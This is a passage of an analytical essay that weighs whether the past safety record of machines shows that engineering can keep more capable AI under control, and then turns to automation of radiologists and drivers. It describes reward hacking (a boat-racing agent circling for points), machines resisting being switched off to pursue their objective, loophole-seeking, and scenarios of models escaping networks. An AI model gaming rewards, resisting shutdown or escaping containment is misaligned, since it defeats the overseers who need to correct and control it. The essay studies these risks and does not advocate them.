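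In a 2019 reply to a critic, Pinker wrote that people who make this kind of argument first imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, and then point out that it must have safeguards. He said that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was making paper clips, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

This is a good objection to treating the story as a forecast, but a poor one to using it to work out what to build, because engineers decide where to put a guard by imagining the machine without it.

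Pinker also argues that a clever machine would have no reason to seize power. He says intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. People want to dominate one another because natural selection favoured those who did, whereas engineers can design a machine without that urge. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* makes a similar argument about the instinct to survive.

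These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If intelligence and goals are separate, a machine may understand what its makers meant by "make paper clips" and still not have the goal of doing it. Its intelligence would then not protect anyone from a badly chosen goal. Pinker could answer that engineers will give the machine the goal of following people's intentions, but that assumes they know how.

He relied on other explanations too. In the Popular Science extract he called the programs of the 2010s idiot savants that could do only what they were set up to do, and observed that none had tried to take over the laboratory. If they were as limited as he said, their good behaviour is little evidence of their engineers' skill. His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one," which works only if everybody follows it. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no project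 to build AGI, but OpenAI said in a charter published the same spring that it would try to build it.

By 2022 Pinker was giving more weight to particular dangers. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), Pinker wrote that systems built to replace workers, sort people or fool them could do so, and that each danger would need its own "combination of policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. Those accidents still kill large numbers of people every year, so the comparison implies only that the harm will be manageable. Aaronson replied to an earlier part of Pinker's case, about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea.

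### LeCun's jet engines

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun compared AI to aviation. He said his opponents imagine that someone will switch on a superintelligent system and it will immediately escape. He likened this to imagining that the builders of the first transatlantic jet would put a thousand people on it without a test flight and hope it didn't blow up. He argued that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and that anyone can think of ways an engine might fail, even if they can't design one that works.

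LeCun calls this process "iterative refinement" in slides quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He argues that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". He also thinks it is too early to ask for details. According to TechSpot, he compared it to asking someone in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe.

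TIME added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, is an example. One broke up in the air in January 1954, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers modified the parts they suspected, and flights began again in March. In April another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that the metal was cracking from fatigue, which the earlier modifications had not fixed.

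The method eventually worked because, after each crash, other people could find the cause and ground the remaining aircraft. LeCun is surely right that engineers can make a dangerous machine safe in this way. Whether they could do so with a superintelligent machine depends on whether people would be able to try again after its first serious failure. He says they would, but the history of jets cannot settle that, because no air crash ever threatened the people investigating it.

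LeCun proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails, and he thinks writing those guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people. In the same interview he says that work on the safety problem has not begun, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. His proposal is for future machines, so it cannot explain why past ones did little harm.

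According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun agrees with many of his opponents that today's language models, which write by predicting one piece of text after another, are uncontrollable, but he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. So although he is the best-known defender of step-by-step engineering, his explanation for today's models is the same as that of people who say machines weren't capable enough to overtake us.

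### What the argument takes for granted

The case for the engineers rests on four assumptions:

- the builders want to keep control
- they test a machine before people depend on it
- somebody notices failures and corrects them
- the machine's goals are the ones its makers gave it

Samuel's reply to Wiener depended only on the last of these claims, which was true of his own program. He had chosen the list of factors, the rule for adjusting their weights and the aim of winning.

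Machine learning has since made that assumption much less secure. Engineers choose the score that training is meant to raise, but they don't set a neural network's connections by hand. The network may score well without doing quite what they wanted, even if, as a defender of Samuel can say, everything still follows from rules that people wrote.

In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat rammed others, caught fire and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average. It had no more will than Samuel's checkers program and had followed the rule it was given, but nobody had intended it to go in circles.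 Wiener's bottle factory illustrates the same problem on a larger scale. The boat race also supports the third assumption, because the researchers could see at once what had gone wrong, and the failure happened in a game.

Neural networks also undermine Samuel's belief that control would grow as machines improved. He expected people to need a better understanding of thinking before they could build a better machine. Researchers built the better machine first, and they still cannot explain in much detail how a large neural network reaches its answers. Samuel may have been right that nobody would copy the brain's wiring, but neural networks are only loosely modelled on the brain, and building them did not require an exact copy.

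The first assumption, that builders want control, is plausible for any company that has to sell its product. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a hopeful view based on it, that safety will "take care of itself" because people will pay for it as they give AI more important work. The essay partly agrees, since an unsafe system that acts on its own is of little use. But it argues that markets, institutions and technical safety work adapt slowly, while AI improves quickly and AI systems act quickly. Wiener had made the same point about a single operator and a single machine.

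Engineers normally test machines before use, but a test is only as good as its resemblance to real conditions, and the machines whose failure would matter most can be the hardest to test. Nobody could have tried out the missile defence that Bundy criticised in the 1980s against a real Soviet attack, just as nobody could train Wiener's war machine on real wars.

### The year-2000 bug

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the danger. Anyone who has predicted trouble from machines can therefore claim that people prevented it by heeding the warning. The best-known test of that claim is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K.

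Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer calculating the age of a loan from 1995 would subtract 95 from 0 and get minus 95 years instead of five. Specialists warned of failures in banking, electricity supply and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent years searching their programs for dates, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. Very little failed on 1 January 2000.

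The programmers who did the work say it succeeded, and they have good evidence. They found the fault in many programs, and programs broke when they set the clocks forward in tests. The fault also did harm in at least one place where people missed it. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and nobody noticed for months. As a result, more than 150 women were given wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

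But Italy, Russia and South Korea started late on the Y2K bug and spent little, and they had no more serious trouble than the United States. The US government had been worried enough to offer embassy staff in Russia and Ukraine the chance to leave. Within the United States, fewer than a third of schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and the schools opened in January much as usual. On this reading, much of the repair work prevented only minor problems. Aaronson briefly mentions the bug, along with disease outbreaks that fizzle, as a case where outsiders did better to doubt the alarm.

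The comparison is imperfect because countries that did little often relied less on computers for essential services, and got much of their software from suppliers who had already repaired it for other customers. A school can also correct its payroll by hand, which a large bank cannot do. These differences may explain why the unprepared places escaped disaster even if the repairs elsewhere were needed. They are a weaker defence of the forecasts of general collapse, because under those forecasts the unprepared places would have suffered most.

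Most likely, the repairs prevented many real faults, some of them serious, but forecasters exaggerated how far the faults would spread, and some of the money bought very little. Aaronson's word "outsiders" matters because people with no programs to maintain lost nothing by ignoring the alarm, while a bank's programmers could not have done the same.

Wiener's warning could have defeated itself in the same way only if somebody had acted on it. The Y2K repairs left behind invoices, test results and corrected programs, but similar evidence is hard to find for Wiener's warning. Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as his example, dismissed him, and the researchers who met at Lake Como in 1972 put off doing anything. The Y2K warning was also unusually easy to act on, because everyone knew what the fault was and when it would strike. Engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward, but they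 have no similar way to see what machines will be able to do in ten years.

### Harm and ability

Engineering control can explain why there was little harm only if the machines would have done more harm without it. This is clearly true of the false missile alarms that Bundy described, which people kept from leading to retaliation. But those warning systems gave wrong information; they did not work against their makers. Samuel, Pinker and LeCun describe no comparable case of engineers stopping a machine that did, and all three made their arguments before the incidents of 2026.

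Control cannot explain why machines lacked ability. The factory machines Samuel described could not see, and no safety rule was the cause. Good engineering may even have made some predictions of replacement come true sooner. Few people would have bought tickets for jets they thought were likely to crash, so the decades of work LeCun describes are part of the reason airliners replaced ocean liners.

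## The view that past safety says little about more capable machines

Some researchers think it is a mistake to take comfort from the safety record of earlier machines. They argue that those machines did little harm because they were too weak to get past anyone who wanted to stop them, so their record is little evidence that safeguards work. On this view, nobody knows how well safeguards would contain a machine that could plan its way around them.

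People who take this view can agree with LeCun that past machines were too weak to be a threat, but they conclude that the trials so far have taught engineers little about machines strong enough to be dangerous. LeCun instead concludes that engineers have time to make later machines safe by trial and error.

### Good's condition

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

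The technology site Gizmodo notes that people who quote this sentence often leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine built, and the condition described what he thought it would need to be safe.

Engineers normally work out how to control a machine before they switch it on. Good expected people to learn this from the machine itself. It would therefore have to be docile before anyone knew how to make it so. People would also have to judge whether its advice was honest, although it understood the subject better than they did.

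Experience with weaker machines is little evidence of whether a more capable one would do what people want. A pocket calculator does what its user wants because it can do nothing else. Good needed a machine that could act against people's wishes but still did what they wanted, and nobody can observe how such a machine behaves until someone builds one.

LeCun's step-by-step method may answer this view. If engineers change a docile machine only slightly, the new version will probably be docile too, and they can check it before changing it again. This works as long as each change adds little ability. Good expected ability to grow explosively once machines began to design machines, which could make the steps too large for this method.

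### Replies to common reassurances

In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers several reasons AI researchers have given for not worrying. Two of them appeal to the past. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, and the other is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so by induction none will.

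Russell thinks these arguments "hardly merit refutation" and doesn't refute them. They fail because induction depends on the new case resembling the old ones in the ways that matter. A calculator can only display its answers, so the safety of a billion calculators is no evidence about the safety of a machine that can send messages, write programs and make plans.

The most common reassurance is that people can always switch a machine off. Russell compares this to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. He argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee the attempt and resist it, even without any wish to live, because it could not reach its objective once it was off. This is convincing for a machine that outthinks people at everything, as Russell describes it, but it doesn't establish how capable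 a machine must be to get around the switch.

Others say the danger is too distant to matter. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take. His comparison is too favourable to his side in one respect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while forecasters have often been wrong by decades about AI and can't calculate whether it will do harm at all. His reply still answers anyone who thinks a distant date alone settles the matter.

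Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, went through a similar list in his 2024 *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He starts from the claim that nobody knows how to ensure that a machine smarter than people would behave as its developers intend. Given the stakes, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that many of the arguments he hears are only intuitions. He also objects to people who talk as though AI will stay at its present level. Before ChatGPT came out, he and most other AI researchers had thought its abilities were decades away.

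Bengio also explains how a safeguard that has always worked might stop working. Suppose engineers give a machine a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the machine can easily reach the goal while obeying every reading of the rules, the rules work as intended. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may find a reading that fits the words but defeats their purpose, as lawyers do when companies pay them to find loopholes.

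For example, an office manager tells a program to cut the electricity bill without switching off any equipment the staff need. A weak program dims the lights in empty rooms. A stronger one, with access to the staff calendar, cancels everyone's shifts so that nobody needs the equipment and it can all be switched off. Both programs follow the same rule, and years of success with the weak one would not have revealed that the rule allows this.

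A more capable machine might also be better at understanding what the manager meant. Today's language models interpret ordinary requests far better than the programs of the 1970s did. But a machine might understand what the manager meant and still not act on it, and one that is good at finding loopholes may know that they are loopholes. Bengio notes that lawmakers keep patching laws as companies find ways around them. He doubts that people would get many chances to make similar fixes with a superintelligent machine, while LeCun expects them to get enough.

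### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Steven Pinker, who trusts ordinary engineering practice to keep machines safe, debated the question with Russell in June 2020. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released their conversation as a podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

Russell and Pinker agreed about more than their writings suggest. Both thought intelligence does not by itself give a machine any particular goal. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or work out how to make AI safe. He also thought superintelligent AI would need major breakthroughs and would arrive later than most experts expected, though probably this century. Pinker granted that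 he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community" if its members needed warning against a machine that would pursue its objective regardless of the consequences.

Russell's forecast depends on people heeding the warnings. If they did, and nothing terrible happened, the outcome would look the same as if there had never been any danger.

Pinker and Russell disagreed about whether a machine would try to protect itself. Russell claims that a machine will preserve itself when this helps it reach its objective. Pinker pointed out that his phone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. The phone is a poor example because it makes no plans. The bee fits Russell's argument as well as Pinker's, because it dies defending its colony, and a machine with a bee's objective might not preserve itself either.

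They also disagreed about how easily a machine could end up with the wrong objective. Pinker repeated his objection that the usual stories depend on designers foolish enough to give a powerful machine a single goal. Even a car, he said, has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and every list leaves something out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A machine that searches hard for the best result will often push things left off the list to extremes.

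Pinker answered that engineers could make tools for particular problems instead of building such machines. This would avoid much of the danger if everyone did it.

Pinker and Russell disagreed mainly about testing. Pinker wanted engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything, but Russell doubted that thorough testing was possible. Intel tested its Pentium chip with billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the chip's arithmetic, which a mathematical proof would have exposed. A superintelligent machine would be much harder to test than a chip, because the result depends on what the machine does to the world, and no test can simulate the whole world.

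Pinker argued in response that if the world is too complicated for people to predict what the machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to predict what people will do. The machine would have to learn by experiment, no faster than the physical world allows, and it would make mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine takes over without making any, and the mistakes make early warnings more likely. But the argument doesn't show that testing would be enough, since a machine that makes mistakes can still do great harm. It is also weaker when the machine is working on software, where it can run thousands of experiments in a day.

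Russell ended with an exchange he had with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had written that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system and use it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which means showing people whatever they are most likely to click on. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years before. Russell asked why, and LeCun said it was the wrong objective.

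Either side can use this story as evidence. Clever engineers gave a system the wrong objective and deployed it to a vast number of people, as Russell says. They also noticed the wrong objective and replaced it, as LeCun's method requires. The system had no way to stop them, and Pinker and Russell disagreed about whether a more capable one could.

### What a quiet record can show

To see how much a peaceful history should count, suppose a company has run the same kind of machine for thirty years without losing control of it. Either the machines could never have escaped control, or they could have and the safeguards prevented it. Before looking at the record, an inspector gives each explanation a 50% chance.

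The inspector then estimates how likely the quiet record would be under each explanation. If the machines were never able to escape, a quiet record was certain, so its likelihood is 1.0. If they were able, the safeguards might have failed at some point, so she puts the likelihood at 0.9. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.50 and 0.45. Thirty years of safety have therefore lowered the probability that the machines were able to escape only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

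For the next year the inspector watches the machines closely. One of them breaks out of its restricted network, and the staff stop it. If the machines were never able to escape, the report of the breach must be mistaken, and she gives such a report a likelihood of 0.02. If they were able, she thinks a year of close observation had an even chance of catching one escaping, so the likelihood is 0.5. Her probability that they were able to escape rises from 47% to 96%, because the one stopped breach is far stronger evidence than the thirty quiet years.

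The table shows the probability of the second explanation when one of her assumptions changes.

| Change | After thirty quiet years | After the stopped breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 96% |
| Able machines would defeat the safeguards in 5% of years | 18% | 84% |
| The second explanation starts at 10% | 9% | 71% |
| A mistaken report has a likelihood of 0.2 | 47% | 69% |

The second row matters most. Its likelihood of 0.9 over thirty years means that the safeguards would fail less than once in 250 years. If capable machines would instead defeat them in 5% of years, thirty years without a failure would have a likelihood of only 0.21, and such a record would be real evidence that the machines were weak. In this example, years without a failure never raise the probability that safeguards were the reason, because weak machines would make such years at least as likely.

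The example leaves out machines that could escape but never try, perhaps because their goals give them no reason to. A record without incidents fits that explanation too. The 96% figure is also not the probability that the safeguards will hold next time. The breach showed that the staff could stop the machine, but also that the restricted network could not contain it.

The inspector's machines also stay the same for thirty years, while real machines change. A breach by a new machine shows little about what older machines could have done, so the breaches AI companies disclosed in 2026 are evidence about recent systems, not about Samuel's checkers program.

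The space shuttle is a real case with similar arithmetic. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts that NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers had met their target. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those 24 flights.

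The boosters provided better evidence. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, and six months before the disaster they warned their managers in writing that a seal might fail and kill people. The evening before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold for the seals to work, but the managers overruled them. Near misses can distinguish between explanations that fit a clean record equally well, but only if the people in charge are willing to count them as evidence.

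### False alarms

If years without catastrophe are such weak evidence of safety, it is fair to ask what could count against predictions of catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a standard case for catastrophe, and complain that the book lacks the evidence its title promises. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. If a quiet year doesn't weaken a forecast of catastrophe, it can't support the forecast either. The forecast then rests entirely on argument, and confident arguments about AI have often been wrong.

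Repeated warnings that don't come true should also lower people's trust in whoever gave them, by an amount that depends on how likely the person said the danger was. Suppose someone warns about five new AI models in turn, and none of them escapes. If each warning gave a 50% chance of escape, the chance that none of the five would escape was only 3%, and people should trust that person much less. If each warning gave a 2% chance, the chance that none would escape was 90%, so the outcome hardly counts against the warnings. Many public warnings give no probability, so readers can't tell how much to hold against them when nothing happens.

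Critics sometimes count precautions as failed predictions. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared that people would use the model to produce spam and false news. The delay may have been too cautious, but OpenAI was not predicting that the model would escape.

A broader version of the objection relies on alarms about things other than machines. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, lists the population bomb and peak oil among many "imminent catastrophes, none of which ever occurred". Another of its examples is a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, according to CSIS. This is a strange example of a false alarm, because the pandemic came almost at once, and estimates that include unreported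 deaths are about twice as high or more.

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay also available on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to someone who argued that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander compares this to reasoning that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

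He then considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story is perhaps meant to remind people of many other needless panics. But people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, so a list of panics is weak evidence unless someone shows that panics are more common than ignored dangers. Nobody seems to have made a fair count. A single example chosen to support a conclusion is even weaker evidence, because anyone who looks for one will find it.

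Alexander admits that his own side does the same. Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this persuasive, but it shows only that one expert was once wrong about what was impossible, so it is no better evidence about AI than the coffee story.

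Alexander is still unsure at the end of the essay what people who argue from coffee are thinking. But if neither side's stories settle the question, each warning has to be judged on its own reasons. Past alarms still matter to someone who knows nothing else about the subject. *Memetic Judo #1* calls them a valid but weak rule of thumb, and argues that anyone who starts from it has a duty to look at the evidence next. The rule's value also depends on how people judge the old alarms. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 argues that people who warned about new technologies foresaw more of the real harms than they get credit for, although the benefits usually outweighed those harms.

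One popular reply to the false-alarm argument claims too much, because it applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that people can only look back from a world that did not end, so every prediction of the end that they can check will have failed. This is a good reason not to treat human survival as proof of safety. But if a machine escaped and killed a thousand people, many others would be alive to report it, so the absence of smaller disasters can still be evidence.

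False alarms and missed dangers also differ in how much harm they do. Price gives the example of an emergency room, where doctors examine many people who aren't having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than an unnecessary examination. A criminal court accepts the opposite error and lets some guilty people go. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention, so those who dismiss the risk from AI carry the heavier burden of proof.

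Pinker objects that this reasoning would justify any expense to prevent any chance of extinction, however small. In the conversation with Russell, he asked whether people should also prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. Bengio adds that the probabilities in question are not tiny, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of harm on the scale of human extinction. The survey is enough to distinguish AI from the gerbils, but it can't show that 5% is correct, because it collects opinions about something nobody has seen.

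False alarms also do harm. Pinker blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for keeping countries dependent on fossil fuels, which have killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. In a 2018 article he gave the Iraq war as another example, and warned that people have limited money, brainpower and anxiety to devote to threats. Freitas-Groff, in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replies that this limit is a reason to devote resources to AI only if the risk is serious, which is the question in dispute.

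Proponents of this view could make it easier to test by saying in advance which machines' safety records would count as evidence. Suppose a laboratory switches off a model's safeguards in a sealed test and finds that the model can break out of an ordinary company network. A company then uses the model for years, keeping detailed records of what it does, and the model has real opportunities to escape. If the records show no escape attempts, each of those years should lower proponents' estimate of the danger, because the model, unlike a pocket calculator, was capable of escaping.

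## Jobs that people kept after machines could do much of the work

It is easier to check whether machines have taken people's jobs than whether machines could escape control, because employers and governments count workers. Radiologists, drivers and airline pilots are useful cases because machines can now do much of their work, some predicted dates for replacing them have passed, and rules still keep many of them in their jobs.

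### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known figure about machines and jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to mark each of 70 occupations according to whether computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then used a statistical program to compare those marks with official ratings of how much dexterity, originality or persuasion each occupation needs. From the pattern it found, they estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70%, which they called high-risk, employed 47% of workers.

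Accountants, for example, got 94%. This was the probability the program gave that accounting belonged with the jobs the researchers had marked as automatable, not the chance that an accountant would lose work by some date. Frey and Osborne suggested that machines might be able to do the high-risk jobs in perhaps a decade or two, and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Readers took this loose prediction about what machines could do as a prediction that machines would replace workers. Brooks began his 2017 essay on mistaken predictions with a claim of this kind.

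The 47% also depends on rating whole occupations. If an occupation is rated above 70%, everyone in it counts towards the total; otherwise, nobody does. But people with the same job title often do different things. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks that individual workers said they did. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

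US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer as saying that people expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants in the 1990s. Spreadsheets took over the routine sums, and accountants moved into advisory work.

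These numbers are strong evidence against the newspapers' version, although its twenty years run until 2033. They are weak evidence about the original estimate, which was about whether machines could do the jobs. Frey and Osborne put the probability that a job could be automated at 89% for taxi drivers, 79% for drivers of heavy lorries, 18% for airline pilots and 0.4% for physicians. Three years later, Hinton predicted that machines would soon take over the work of one group of physicians, radiologists.

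### Radiologists

Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though it "might be 10 years". Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, found the argument compelling, and nobody on stage objected. But Gans points out that Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could do, not on how hospitals work. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.

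Machines outperformed radiologists at some narrow tasks almost at once. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such programs look for one condition in one type of image. Mousa writes that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

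In 2021, when Hinton's five-year deadline passed, the largest trials of AI in breast-cancer screening were only beginning. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which software marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), but that difference could easily be chance. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European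 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show what would happen if none did. A German study gets closer to an answer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered about 462,000 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use a program that tagged 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and the clinics would have called back 15% fewer women for further tests.

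The radiologists who read those normal scans anyway found 20 cancers among about 155,000 women, or one in every 7,700. At an average of 39 seconds a scan, that is about 84 hours of one reader's time for each cancer. Whether this is worth paying for depends on money and risk as much as on what machines can do. The study has weaknesses. It was not randomised, the company that makes the program helped carry it out, and the researchers have not yet counted the cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

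In the United States, the rule that does most to keep radiologists reading scans governs payment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that left out the physician would lose that payment, however accurate its software was.

Approval rules have had a more mixed effect. They have not kept AI out of radiology, which accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to GigHz's press release *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). Programs that draft a whole report could replace more of a radiologist's work, but Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had not yet authorised several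 new ones, although some practices were using them in research studies.

Liability also discourages hospitals from giving radiologists' work to AI. More than 38% of American radiologists have faced a malpractice suit, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* reports that some insurers refuse to cover any malpractice that AI causes. Gans thinks these insurers are responding to a real risk, because a faulty program could harm thousands of patients, while a careless doctor harms one at a time.

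Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He is prepared to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation permits it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz has a budget to protect, which gives him a financial reason to be confident in the software, but he would also make the decision.

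Even so, the rules cannot explain why the profession has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it did ten years ago, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026, 1,470 radiology vacancies had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

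One reason radiologists have kept their jobs is that demand for their work has grown. The average radiologist's caseload rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce. The other reason is that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Mousa. Radiologists spend the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

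To estimate roughly how much these two facts matter, suppose software cut all diagnostic reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial. That is a generous assumption, because much of the Swedish saving came from dropping a second reader, and American clinics usually have only one. Radiologists would save 44% of a third of their time, or about 15%. If all their work had grown by 25% since 2018, as the number of scans did, they would still have about 7% more to do than they had then.

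Hinton's prediction therefore held for a number of separate readings but not for the profession as a whole. The payment rule helps explain why American doctors still read the easiest scans. Hospitals want more radiologists than before because demand is growing and two-thirds of the job is work the software does not do.

Gans argues that if radiologists have kept their jobs despite being so exposed to AI, people should be more confident about other jobs. His argument holds only if radiologists kept their jobs for reasons that other workers share. But few office jobs are funded by a public insurer that pays only for work done by a person, and demand for office work need not rise as the population ages.

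### Drivers

In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Also in 2016, Ford promised driverless cars for taxi fleets by 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected most of its rides to be in driverless cars by then. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020.

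Nobody met these dates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Its cars took until early 2023 to complete a million miles with nobody at the wheel, as Waymo reported in *First million rider-only miles* (2023).

Rules do not explain these failures. Tesla could legally have made its cross-country drive with a person behind the wheel, ready to take over, but it never showed such a drive. Arizona had invited companies to test driverless cars since 2015, and from 2018 it required little more than a written statement that a car without a driver could obey traffic law. Companies still could not fill Phoenix with driverless taxis by 2020, because the cars could not yet handle enough of the situations that arise on a road.

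Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver and had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. The company estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025. It also estimates that crashes causing serious injury or death were reduced by 95%.

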